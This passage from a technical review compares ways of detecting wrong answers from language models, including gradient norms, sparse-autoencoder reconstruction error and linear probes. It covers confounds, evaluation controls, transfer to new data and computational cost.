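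Pooling answers from several models can reverse the apparent relationship between gradient norm and correctness. Suppose model A has norms near 1 and gets 40% of its answers right, while model B has norms near 10 and gets 70% right. A regression on the pooled answers will associate large norms with right answers, even if large norms go with errors within each model. Ranking each model's norms separately before pooling would remove this effect and show whether large norms go with right answers within models.

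Adding $p(1-p)$ to the regression gave averages of 0.45 on TriviaQA and 0.48 on TruthfulQA. Phi-4 reached 0.61 on both. Grünefeld and colleagues credit this to $p(1-p)$, which they argue transfers because it depends only on output probabilities. Llama 3.2's results contradict this. Its combined score was 0.35 on TriviaQA and 0.33 on TruthfulQA, although the same two inputs had reached 0.67 and 0.68 when the regression was fitted to Llama 3.2 itself. Its norm alone scored close to chance, so the regression most likely used $p(1-p)$ in the wrong direction. Testing $p(1-p)$ alone would settle this.

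### New to the SAE, familiar to the model

Reconstruction error has a confound that gradients lack, because it depends on a second network with its own training data. An SAE trained on English prose may reconstruct code badly even if the language model was trained on a lot of code and writes it well. The error would then be high because code is new to the SAE.

A 2024 stress test examined public SAEs for GPT-2 small that had been trained on 128-token passages, although the model can read 1,024 tokens. On ordinary web text, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents stayed normal up to about the 128th token, then rose steeply. The early layers were the worst affected, while some later ones stayed normal up to about 200 tokens. The hidden states at late positions had, if anything, slightly smaller norms than the earlier ones, so their size doesn't explain the rise.

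In the first layer, position is the likely cause. The SAE reconstructs the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its position, and its training did not include the vectors for later positions. This explains less in deeper layers, where the position vector is only a small part of the hidden state.

GPT-2 could use these long passages. Given 20 sentences of a children's story and then a sentence with a missing word, it chose the right word 41.9% of the time. Replacing an early layer's hidden states with the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstructions reduced its accuracy to about zero. An operator who treated the SAE's poor reconstructions as a sign of the model's uncertainty would have distrusted the model on every long passage.

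The stress test also included 1,000 shorter passages for which GPT-2 had to supply the last word, and it got 26.6% of them right. Reconstruction errors had roughly the same distribution whether GPT-2 was right or wrong. This evidence is a plot for one small model, and the error is averaged over the whole passage, which could hide a signal in the last few tokens. But the plot shows no sign that reconstruction error identifies wrong answers in ordinary passages.

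Researchers have debated online whether an SAE can reveal anomalies. One objected that an SAE can only represent what its training data contained, so the anomaly would have to be in that data. Another replied that a missing direction could also reveal the anomaly, because the SAE would reconstruct the input unusually badly. A third asked why sparsity should matter, since any autoencoder with limited capacity would also fail on unusual inputs and might be easier to train.

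The reply about missing directions applies only to inputs whose hidden states are new in some way. A model's hidden states might look ordinary even when it behaves unusually, for example by applying a familiar rule in the wrong situation.

### Size and sparsity

The size of the hidden state can change reconstruction error, and the effect depends on the SAE's design. Suppose the dictionary has one direction for each entry of the hidden state (3, 2, 1). The squared error is 1 for a TopK SAE that keeps two latents and 0.75 for an SAE with an L1 penalty of 1. Doubling the hidden state to (6, 4, 2) raises the TopK error to 4 but leaves its relative error at 7%. With the L1 penalty, the error stays at 0.75, so the relative error falls from 5.4% to 1.3%.

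Dividing the reconstruction error by the hidden state's squared length removes the effect of length in the first design but introduces one in the second. A safer method is to use ordinary text to fit a prediction of the error from the hidden state's length, then score each token by how far its error exceeds that prediction.

The sparsity setting can even reverse which of two tokens has the larger reconstruction error. With the same dictionary, a TopK SAE that keeps one latent leaves a squared error of 9 on the hidden state (3, 3, 0) and 2 on (4, 1, 1). If it keeps two latents, the errors are 0 and 1. The model and its hidden states are the same in both cases, so a result that holds at only one sparsity setting is weak evidence about the model.

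### When the grader shares the bias

Testing an uncertainty signal requires labels that mark which answers are wrong, and an automatic grader's mistakes can correlate with the signal. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish these mistakes from ones unrelated to the uncertainty score, which tend to pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any. When the mistakes and the score both depend on something else, such as length, the mistakes can systematically raise or lower a method's AUROC.

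ROUGE-L, a common grader, compares the word sequence in an answer with the one in a reference. Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "It is Paris" contains that word, but only one of its three words matches, so its combined score is 0.5. "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29. With the usual threshold of 0.3, the grader marks the first answer right and the second wrong.

Suppose that 40 of 100 short answers and 40 of 100 long ones are actually wrong, but the grader also marks half of the correct long answers as wrong. Length has a true AUROC of 0.50, but its AUROC measured against the grader's labels would be 0.65. This bias could make a summed gradient norm look better than it is, and an averaged one look worse.

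The effect is large in practice. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested six detectors with ROUGE-L and again with a language model as judge. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answer's tokens were, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. This is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. The best method also changed, from a measure of how many directions the hidden states occupy (0.93 under ROUGE-L) to semantic entropy (0.73 under the judge).

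*The Illusion of Progress* also found that simple measures of answer length could match or beat elaborate detectors. Santilli and colleagues suggest that the choice of grader partly explains why length does so well. Across seven graders, four models and four datasets, length did well when the grader compared words or embeddings but ranked last when a language model judged the answers. They also had people label 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed most closely with those labels.

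This matters for the gradient results because Liew and colleagues graded EPGS with embeddings and with shared words, and length can bias both. Grünefeld and colleagues and Kamat and colleagues used language-model judges, and Kamat and colleagues report near-perfect agreement with people on 500 answers they checked by hand. Such a judge can still distort the comparison if the same model also supplies the uncertainty signal, because it may repeat its mistakes in both.

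### Controls for both signals

The simplest control is to divide the answers into groups of similar length and compute the AUROC within each. In the example of the 200 answers, this would expose the length score at once. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a detector that reads a model's internal states:

| Answer length in characters | Share in the positive class | AUROC, internal detector | AUROC, external judge |
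|---|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 45% | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 90–127 | 61% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 128–173 | 58% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 174–853 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

A score based only on length group would reach an AUROC of about 0.59 on these answers, so length can't explain the detector's results. The last group still covers a wide range of lengths, so a detector could gain something from length within it. Among the longest tenth of answers, the detector's AUROC was 0.87, with an uncertainty of 0.08, which is too imprecise to tell whether it beat the judge.

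Grouping answers by several factors at once soon leaves too few in each group. With four groups each for length, confidence and rarity, there are 64 combinations, and TruthfulQA's 817 questions would average about 13 in each. The alternative is to fit one model that predicts errors from length, confidence and rarity, and a second that also uses the gradient norm or reconstruction error. The evidence for the signal is only how much better the second model predicts errors on answers that were not used to fit either model.

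The first model has to describe confidence well, or the signal will get credit for information about confidence that the model left out. Grünefeld and colleagues used the average of $p(1-p)$ over the tokens in theirs. One very improbable token in a long answer barely changes that average but may change the gradient a lot. The gradient could then appear to add information that the lowest token probability would have supplied. For a fair comparison, the first model should include the lowest and average token probabilities and the average entropy.

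Controls can also remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. For example, a model may hedge and write more because it is unsure, so holding length fixed would hide some of the signal's relationship to uncertainty. If a signal fails only after this control, it may still measure uncertainty, but an operator could get the same warning more simply from the length of the response.

To rule out question difficulty, researchers can sample several answers to each question, keep the questions that produced both right and wrong answers, and compare scores only between answers to the same question. The subject, the rarity of the fact and the length of the prompt are then identical, so they can't explain a signal's success. This comparison also shows whether a signal can distinguish right answers from wrong ones or only easy questions from hard ones. It leaves out questions that the model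 gets wrong every time, so it can't show whether a signal detects errors that the model makes repeatedly.

### Controls for reconstruction error

Researchers can test whether the SAE's dictionary matters by comparing the SAE with methods that don't have one. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps a fixed number of the directions along which hidden states vary most and discards the rest. A dense autoencoder passes the hidden state through a small layer without requiring most of its entries to be zero. If either method's reconstruction error predicts wrong answers as well as the SAE's does, the signal comes from unusual hidden states in general, and missing dictionary directions aren't needed to explain it. The comparison is fair only if all the methods use the same training text and have a similar average reconstruction error.

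Retraining the SAE on different text tests whether its training data produced the result. One SAE could be trained on prose and another on prose and code, with the same dictionary size and sparsity. The language model doesn't change, so neither do its answers and mistakes. If the first SAE flags questions about code and the second doesn't, the flags came from the lack of code in the first SAE's training data. Suresh and colleagues retrained their SAE from different random starting points, which rules out chance variation between training runs but not an effect of the training data. The training passages should also be as long as the test prompts, or token position alone will separate the passages from the prompts.

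### Keeping the final test separate

Every choice of layer, sparsity setting or noise level gives researchers another chance to tune a method to the test data. Igoe and colleagues tried 48 combinations of feature size and output measure on the ImageNet tests. Changing how they measured feature size raised the best average AUROC from 0.879 to 0.917, but they acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair because they searched on the test data. Researchers can avoid this by making these choices on one set of questions, then reporting results on a set that differs in subject and format, and then on another model. For gradient norms, the second model needs its own labelled answers to set a threshold, but researchers should decide whether a high norm indicates more or less uncertainty before looking at those answers.

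## Does either signal add anything to a probe on hidden states?

A probe and a reconstruction error can start from the same hidden state. The probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results, while the reconstruction error is the length of whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. A trained SAE always gives the same error for the same hidden state, so the error can't contain information about the answer that the hidden state lacks. If $y$ records whether the answer is right, $h$ is the hidden state and $e(h)$ is the error, then

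$$I[y; e(h)] \le I[y; h]$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

This inequality limits the best possible classifier, but a linear probe may perform far worse than that classifier. Suppose an SAE has only the direction (1, 0), one right answer has the hidden state (1, 0), and two wrong answers have (1, 2) and (1, −2). Any weighted sum of the entries puts the right answer exactly midway between the two wrong ones, so the probe's AUROC is 0.5. The squared reconstruction error is 0 for the right answer and 4 for both wrong ones, so using the error as the score gives an AUROC of 1. This error is the square of the second entry, so it adds no information to the hidden state, but it puts the information in a form that a linear probe can use.

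Real hidden states probably leave less room for this. Engels and colleagues could predict most of the variation in squared error with a linear rule, so a linear probe can use most of what the error contains. More flexible probes also don't seem to detect much that linear ones miss. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on three models and four datasets, and the best AUROCs of the two probe types never differed by more than 0.01. Each probe had only about 280 training examples, though, which may be too few for a neural network to learn a subtle pattern.

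A ready-made score could help most when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled answers and hidden states of 4,096 entries, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. An SAE is trained on unlabelled text, and its reconstruction error reduces each hidden state to one number, which leaves much less room for overfitting.

The inequality also assumes that the probe and the SAE use the same layer and token. A reconstruction error averaged over a whole answer may contain information that the last token's hidden state lacks. The matching baseline would be a probe that also uses every token in the answer.

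### What a gradient can contain

For a one-token answer, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the model's final matrix depends only on the last hidden state and the chosen token, because the model computes the output probabilities from that hidden state. The gradient therefore adds no information to a probe that already has the hidden state and the token.

The gradient of the whole network also depends on other layers and positions, so a probe on one hidden state may lack some of the information in the gradient. A probe on all the hidden states would in principle have that information, because the weights are the same for every question, but it would have to learn to approximate a backward pass from a limited number of labels.

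A gradient method could beat a one-layer probe because sensitivity to the weights is informative, or just because the method uses more layers or a stronger classifier.

### How accurate are probes?

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3 models of three sizes. They used trivia questions, school mathematics problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA, with between 6,473 and 10,000 training questions per dataset. They chose each probe's layer using a separate validation set. The models wrote their own answers, so the task was to detect mistakes they had actually made.

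They also tried adding a few learned vectors to the input, usually at the beginning. The language model processes these vectors as if they were tokens, and training adjusts them until the resulting hidden state is easier for the probe to read. The model's own weights don't change. These are the AUROCs of the ordinary probe and of the probe with learned vectors:

| Model | TriviaQA: probe | TriviaQA: with vectors | GSM8K: probe | GSM8K: with vectors | MedQA: probe | MedQA: with vectors |
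|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.514 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.700 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.755 | 0.868 | 0.704 | 0.783 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

The ordinary probe predicts moderately well, with most scores between 0.70 and 0.82. It fails with the smallest model on medical questions, possibly because a model this weak mostly guesses and its hidden states don't separate correct guesses from wrong ones.

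On TriviaQA, the learned vectors raised the AUROC by 0.11 for the largest model, using the same frozen weights and a linear readout. An ordinary linear probe therefore leaves a good deal of accessible information unused, and a gradient method that beats it by 0.1 may be using information that a better probe could also recover.

Aiersilan's linear probes scored much higher, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00 on TruthfulQA, HaluEval, a collection of factual claims and a set of artificial true and false statements. But the datasets supplied the answers, so the probes only had to recognise false statements written by somebody else. Each test set also had only about 80 items, and the reported layer was the best of 29 or 33, apparently chosen by its test score. The results show that models represent the difference between many true and false statements, but they are little evidence of how often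 a probe would catch a model's own mistakes.

### What happens on new data

A probe can do well by learning something other than whether an answer is wrong, such as which task the answer came from. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of this in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked statements that the supplied source didn't support. RAGTruth combines answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers to questions, and 46% of its summaries.

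A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.71 on this collection, about the same as two published detectors that use hidden states (0.70 and 0.71). A linear probe could also identify the business descriptions perfectly from the hidden states, so a detector trained on the mixture can easily learn to recognize the task instead of the errors.

Within each task, linear probes still predicted errors to some extent, but that ability nearly vanished when Dubanowska and colleagues applied them to answers about SQuAD passages:

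| Probe input and test data | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, RAGTruth | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Hidden states, SQuAD | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| SAE latents, RAGTruth | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| SAE latents, SQuAD | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

A linear probe trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another had AUROCs from 0.45 to 0.56. Different labeling can't explain this drop, because people marked the unsupported statements in all of RAGTruth's tasks. It may explain part of the drop on SQuAD, where a language model labeled short answers by comparing them with references.

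Mrykhin and Malykh found the same weakness with Gemma 3 12B. They trained on two of their three datasets and tested on the third, and the linear probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The learned vectors raised the score on TriviaQA from 0.55 to 0.63 but lowered it on GSM8K from 0.57 to 0.52.

Transfer isn't always this poor. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a detector on the latents of Llama 2 7B. When it was trained on RAGTruth's summaries, it scored 0.83 on the questions and 0.64 on the business descriptions. When it was trained on all of RAGTruth, it scored 0.80 and 0.76 on two collections of summaries that it hadn't seen. But a detector trained on the first of those collections scored only 0.53 on RAGTruth.

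The two studies use different parts of each answer, which may explain some of the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues record each latent's highest value anywhere in the answer, while the linear probes of Dubanowska and colleagues use only the last token. An invented date in the middle of a long summary may leave little trace at the last token. The variety of the training data also seems to matter, since RAGTruth covers three tasks and each of the other datasets covers one.

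### Grad Detect and a last-layer probe

Kamat and colleagues report the most direct comparison between gradients and hidden states. Grad Detect compares the gradient directions of a new question with averages from labelled questions. Its rival is a small neural network trained on hidden states from the last layer. These are the ranges of AUROC on TriviaQA across eleven models:

| Method | AUROC |
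|---|---|
| Last-layer probe | 0.69–0.77 |
| Confidence | 0.73–0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74–0.81 |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | 0.80–0.85 |
| Grad Detect, all layers | 0.81–0.86 |

Grad Detect beat the probe by 0.09 to 0.14 on every model. Kamat and colleagues conclude that gradients provide information that activations don't.

The probe looks too weak to support that conclusion. It scored below confidence on all eleven models, although the text states that it outperformed every output-based method. A trained probe that does worse than the model's top probability probably uses the wrong layer or too little data. The last layer is a poor choice. Mrykhin and Malykh's probes typically worked best 7 to 11 layers before the end, and Aiersilan's probes did best on natural text in the middle or later part of the network.

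The two methods also differ in how many layers they use and in their classifiers. Grad Detect feeds measurements from every layer to a small transformer, which can learn how the layers interact. Training the same transformer on hidden states from the same layers would show how much of the benefit comes from gradients and how much from using many layers. Kamat and colleagues' layer tests suggest that the number of layers isn't the whole explanation, since the last five alone did nearly as well as all of them, but even five could give the classifier an advantage over a probe on a single layer.

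Grad Detect's lead of 0.07 to 0.08 over confidence is more informative because confidence has no layer to choose and no classifier to tune. It shows that the trained gradient method uses information that the top probability doesn't contain. A good probe might capture that information too. Mrykhin and Malykh's probe with learned vectors reached 0.86 on TriviaQA with an 8-billion-parameter model, about the same as Grad Detect with models of similar size, but the models and labels differ too much to rank the two methods.

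### AURORA on new datasets

A gradient method could also be worth using if it transferred to new data better than probes, even if it did no better on familiar data. Zhang and colleagues make this case for AURORA, which measures how a training step would rotate the model's weights. They compare it mainly with a detector called HARP. HARP uses the model's final matrix to split each hidden state into two parts and trains a classifier on the part its developers associate with reasoning.

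When the training and test questions came from the same collection, HARP had the higher average balanced accuracy on all four models, by 0.001 to 0.018. For the transfer test, Zhang and colleagues trained each detector on one of four collections and averaged its scores over all four. AURORA had the higher average in 14 of the 16 pairings of model and training collection.

Those averages include the collection used for training. Excluding that collection, AURORA leads in 13 of the 16 pairings, with an overall balanced accuracy of about 0.80 against 0.76 for HARP. Almost all of this lead comes from detectors trained on HaluEval, for which AURORA averages 0.81 and HARP 0.69. For detectors trained on the other three collections, the averages are 0.80 and 0.79.

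AURORA therefore has a clear advantage after training on HaluEval and almost none otherwise. HaluEval's wrong answers come from another model, so HARP may have learned stylistic features that don't occur elsewhere. If so, AURORA's measurements were less affected by that style, which is a real benefit but a narrower one than better transfer in general.

Zhang and colleagues don't appear to have neglected HARP as a baseline. They used early stopping for the baselines and generally reported them at their best decision threshold, while fixing AURORA's at 0.5, which favours the baselines. However, they chose the number of singular directions in AURORA partly because it gave the best average across the four test collections, so the transfer scores used to evaluate the method also influenced its design. They also didn't include a linear probe on a well-chosen layer, so the comparison can't show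 whether AURORA would beat the simplest alternative.

HARP's results are also a reason to be less pessimistic about hidden states, because HARP transferred between HotpotQA and TriviaQA with balanced accuracies from 0.83 to 0.99. Both datasets consist of factual questions with short answers, so this transfer is easier than moving from summaries to reading comprehension.

### SAE latents and raw hidden states

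The closest evidence on SAEs comes from comparing probes on latents with probes on hidden states. The latents represent the part of a hidden state that the SAE reconstructs, so these comparisons don't test reconstruction error.

Xiong and colleagues' detector, RAGLens, selects the 1,000 or so latents that are individually most informative about the label, fits a separate curve for each one, and adds up the results. With Llama 2 7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.71 for an earlier probe on hidden states. Some of the 0.84 could come from recognising business descriptions, but RAGLens also scored between 0.82 and 0.88 when trained and tested within a single task.

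To find out how much the latents contributed, Xiong and colleagues replaced them with raw hidden states and kept the rest of the method. The two versions did about equally well with many dimensions. As the number of dimensions was reduced, the hidden-state version lost accuracy faster, especially on the two summary-only datasets. Most of RAGLens's lead over the earlier probe therefore seems to come from how it selects and combines its inputs. The SAE helps by concentrating the useful information in fewer numbers, which makes a detector easier to inspect. For example, one selected latent in Llama 3.1 8B tended to be active where the model was about to write an unsupported number or date.

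Another of their tests separates the effect of the SAE's directions from the effect of its sparsity. On three collections, detectors did better with the encoder's values from before it set most of them to zero than with the final latents. The accuracy gap was 0.02 on RAGTruth and 0.12 on one of the summary collections. Zeroing thus discards information that the detector could use, as the information argument allows.

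Dubanowska and colleagues found no consistent benefit from latents. In the table above, the latent probes are slightly better than the linear probes on questions and slightly worse on the other two tasks. On SQuAD, neither kind does much better than guessing.

Latents have a larger advantage in *HalluSAE*, which selects 100 latents in Gemma 2 9B that push the output towards a wrong answer and away from the right one. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 for two detectors that use hidden states. But Aiersilan's linear probes reached 0.998 on HaluEval questions with three other models. Aiersilan's task was easier because the models were given the supporting passage, but the hidden-state baseline that scored 0.79 may still have been poorly tuned. After training on HaluEval, *HalluSAE* scored 0.80 on TriviaQA and the better baseline scored 0.79, so most of the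 lead disappeared on new questions.

A few latents can also predict errors. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* examined Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU multiple-choice questions. It looked for latents that were more active both when the model was right but unsure and when it was confident but wrong than when it was confident and right. Three such latents in one middle layer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. Using them to decide which answers to withhold raised accuracy from 62% to 81%, with the model still answering 53% of the questions.

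The entropy of the model's four answer probabilities did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805, and requires no SAE or labels. It would probably allow a similar trade-off between accuracy and coverage, but on that trade-off the study compared the latents only with giving the model an "I don't know" option. Latents that responded to wrong answers but not to uncertainty predicted correctness little better than chance, so the three successful latents may mostly reproduce the uncertainty already in the output. A classifier combining them with entropy would show whether they add anything, and a probe on the same layer's hidden states would show whether the SAE was needed.

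Researchers could test reconstruction error directly in a similar experiment by training a probe on the hidden state, adding the length of the error as another input, and measuring the gain on new answers. Any gain would have to come from making information easier for the probe to use. Since raw hidden states already work as well as latents when the detector can use enough dimensions, I expect a small gain when labels are plentiful and possibly a larger one when they are scarce.

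### Labels, access and time

The methods differ in what an operator has to supply:

| Score | Labelled answers | Access | Work beyond producing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | None | Output probabilities | Almost none |
| Linear probe | For training | Hidden states | One dot product |
| Reconstruction error | None | Hidden states and a trained SAE | One pass through the SAE |
| Gradient norm | None | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
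| Grad Detect | For training | Weights | About half to one extra forward pass |
| Semantic entropy | None | Sampled answers | About ten more answers |

"None" in the second column means that computing the score requires no labels. An operator still needs labels to choose a threshold and, for gradient norms, a direction.

A probe on a hidden state with 4,096 entries takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with billions in a forward pass. Reconstruction error also takes little computation once the SAE is trained. One public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 latents, so encoding a token takes about 134 million multiplications, less than 2% of what the model uses for that token. Training an SAE takes far more computation, but groups have released trained SAEs for several open models.

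Kamat and colleagues timed Grad Detect on a 3-billion-parameter model. A forward pass alone took 45 milliseconds. Adding Grad Detect raised the total to 68 milliseconds for the last five layers and 92 for all layers, about 1.5 and 2 times as long. Semantic entropy took 450 milliseconds, exactly the time of ten forward passes. Sampling an answer takes roughly one pass per token, so longer answers would take more time than this figure suggests. Collecting gradients for training was much slower, at two to four hours per 1,000 questions, or 7 to 14 seconds each, perhaps because the researchers had to store and compare very large gradients.

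AURORA also takes time to set up. Decomposing the weight matrices took 649 minutes at the chosen setting, but an operator should have to do this only once because the original weights don't change between questions.

The plain gradient norm was 46 to 107 times faster than competing sampling-based methods. This makes it an attractive replacement for sampling, but not for a probe or confidence, since neither requires a backward pass. Storing activations for the backward pass also takes extra memory, which can matter more than time on a busy server.

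All of the internal methods need an open model, but it doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh applied probes trained on one model to answers from another. The probe on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, did best for most of the models that wrote answers. Someone using a closed model could therefore pass each question and answer to an open model and probe that. A gradient norm or reconstruction error obtained this way would be a measurement of the open model, and may have little to do with how uncertain the closed model was.

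### When a label-free score is worth having

Training a probe requires examples of wrong answers, which take a lot of checking to find when errors are rare. If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, someone has to check about 2,000 answers to find 100 mistakes. Medical or legal answers may need a specialist to check them, and for some questions nobody can supply a reliable label. When a probe can't be trained for lack of labels, a label-free score is useful even with an AUROC of 0.65.

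A signal that needs no training can be more useful than a probe trained on a different dataset. In the *HalluSAE* experiments, a hidden-state probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.79 on that dataset but only 0.64 on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy scored 0.72 without any training. The other hidden-state detector transferred well enough to beat both on TriviaQA.

Gradient norms and reconstruction error also need to improve on other label-free scores, such as confidence. Confidence takes almost no extra time to compute, so a gradient norm is worth its backward pass only if it improves on confidence for the questions at hand. In tests by Grünefeld and colleagues, the improvement was slight at best. Reconstruction error has not yet been shown to improve on confidence.

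Reconstruction error might be more useful as a check on the probe. A probe gives a score for every hidden state, including those unlike anything in its training data, where its AUROC may be close to 0.5. When reconstruction error is high, the operator could ignore the probe's score and send the question to a person. This use depends on the error detecting unfamiliar inputs, for which there is better evidence than for its detecting wrong answers. The SAE's training text would have to resemble the probe's, or the error would flag inputs that are unfamiliar to the SAE rather than to the probe. Mahalanobis distance, calculated from the probe's own training examples, avoids that problem and doesn't need an SAE.
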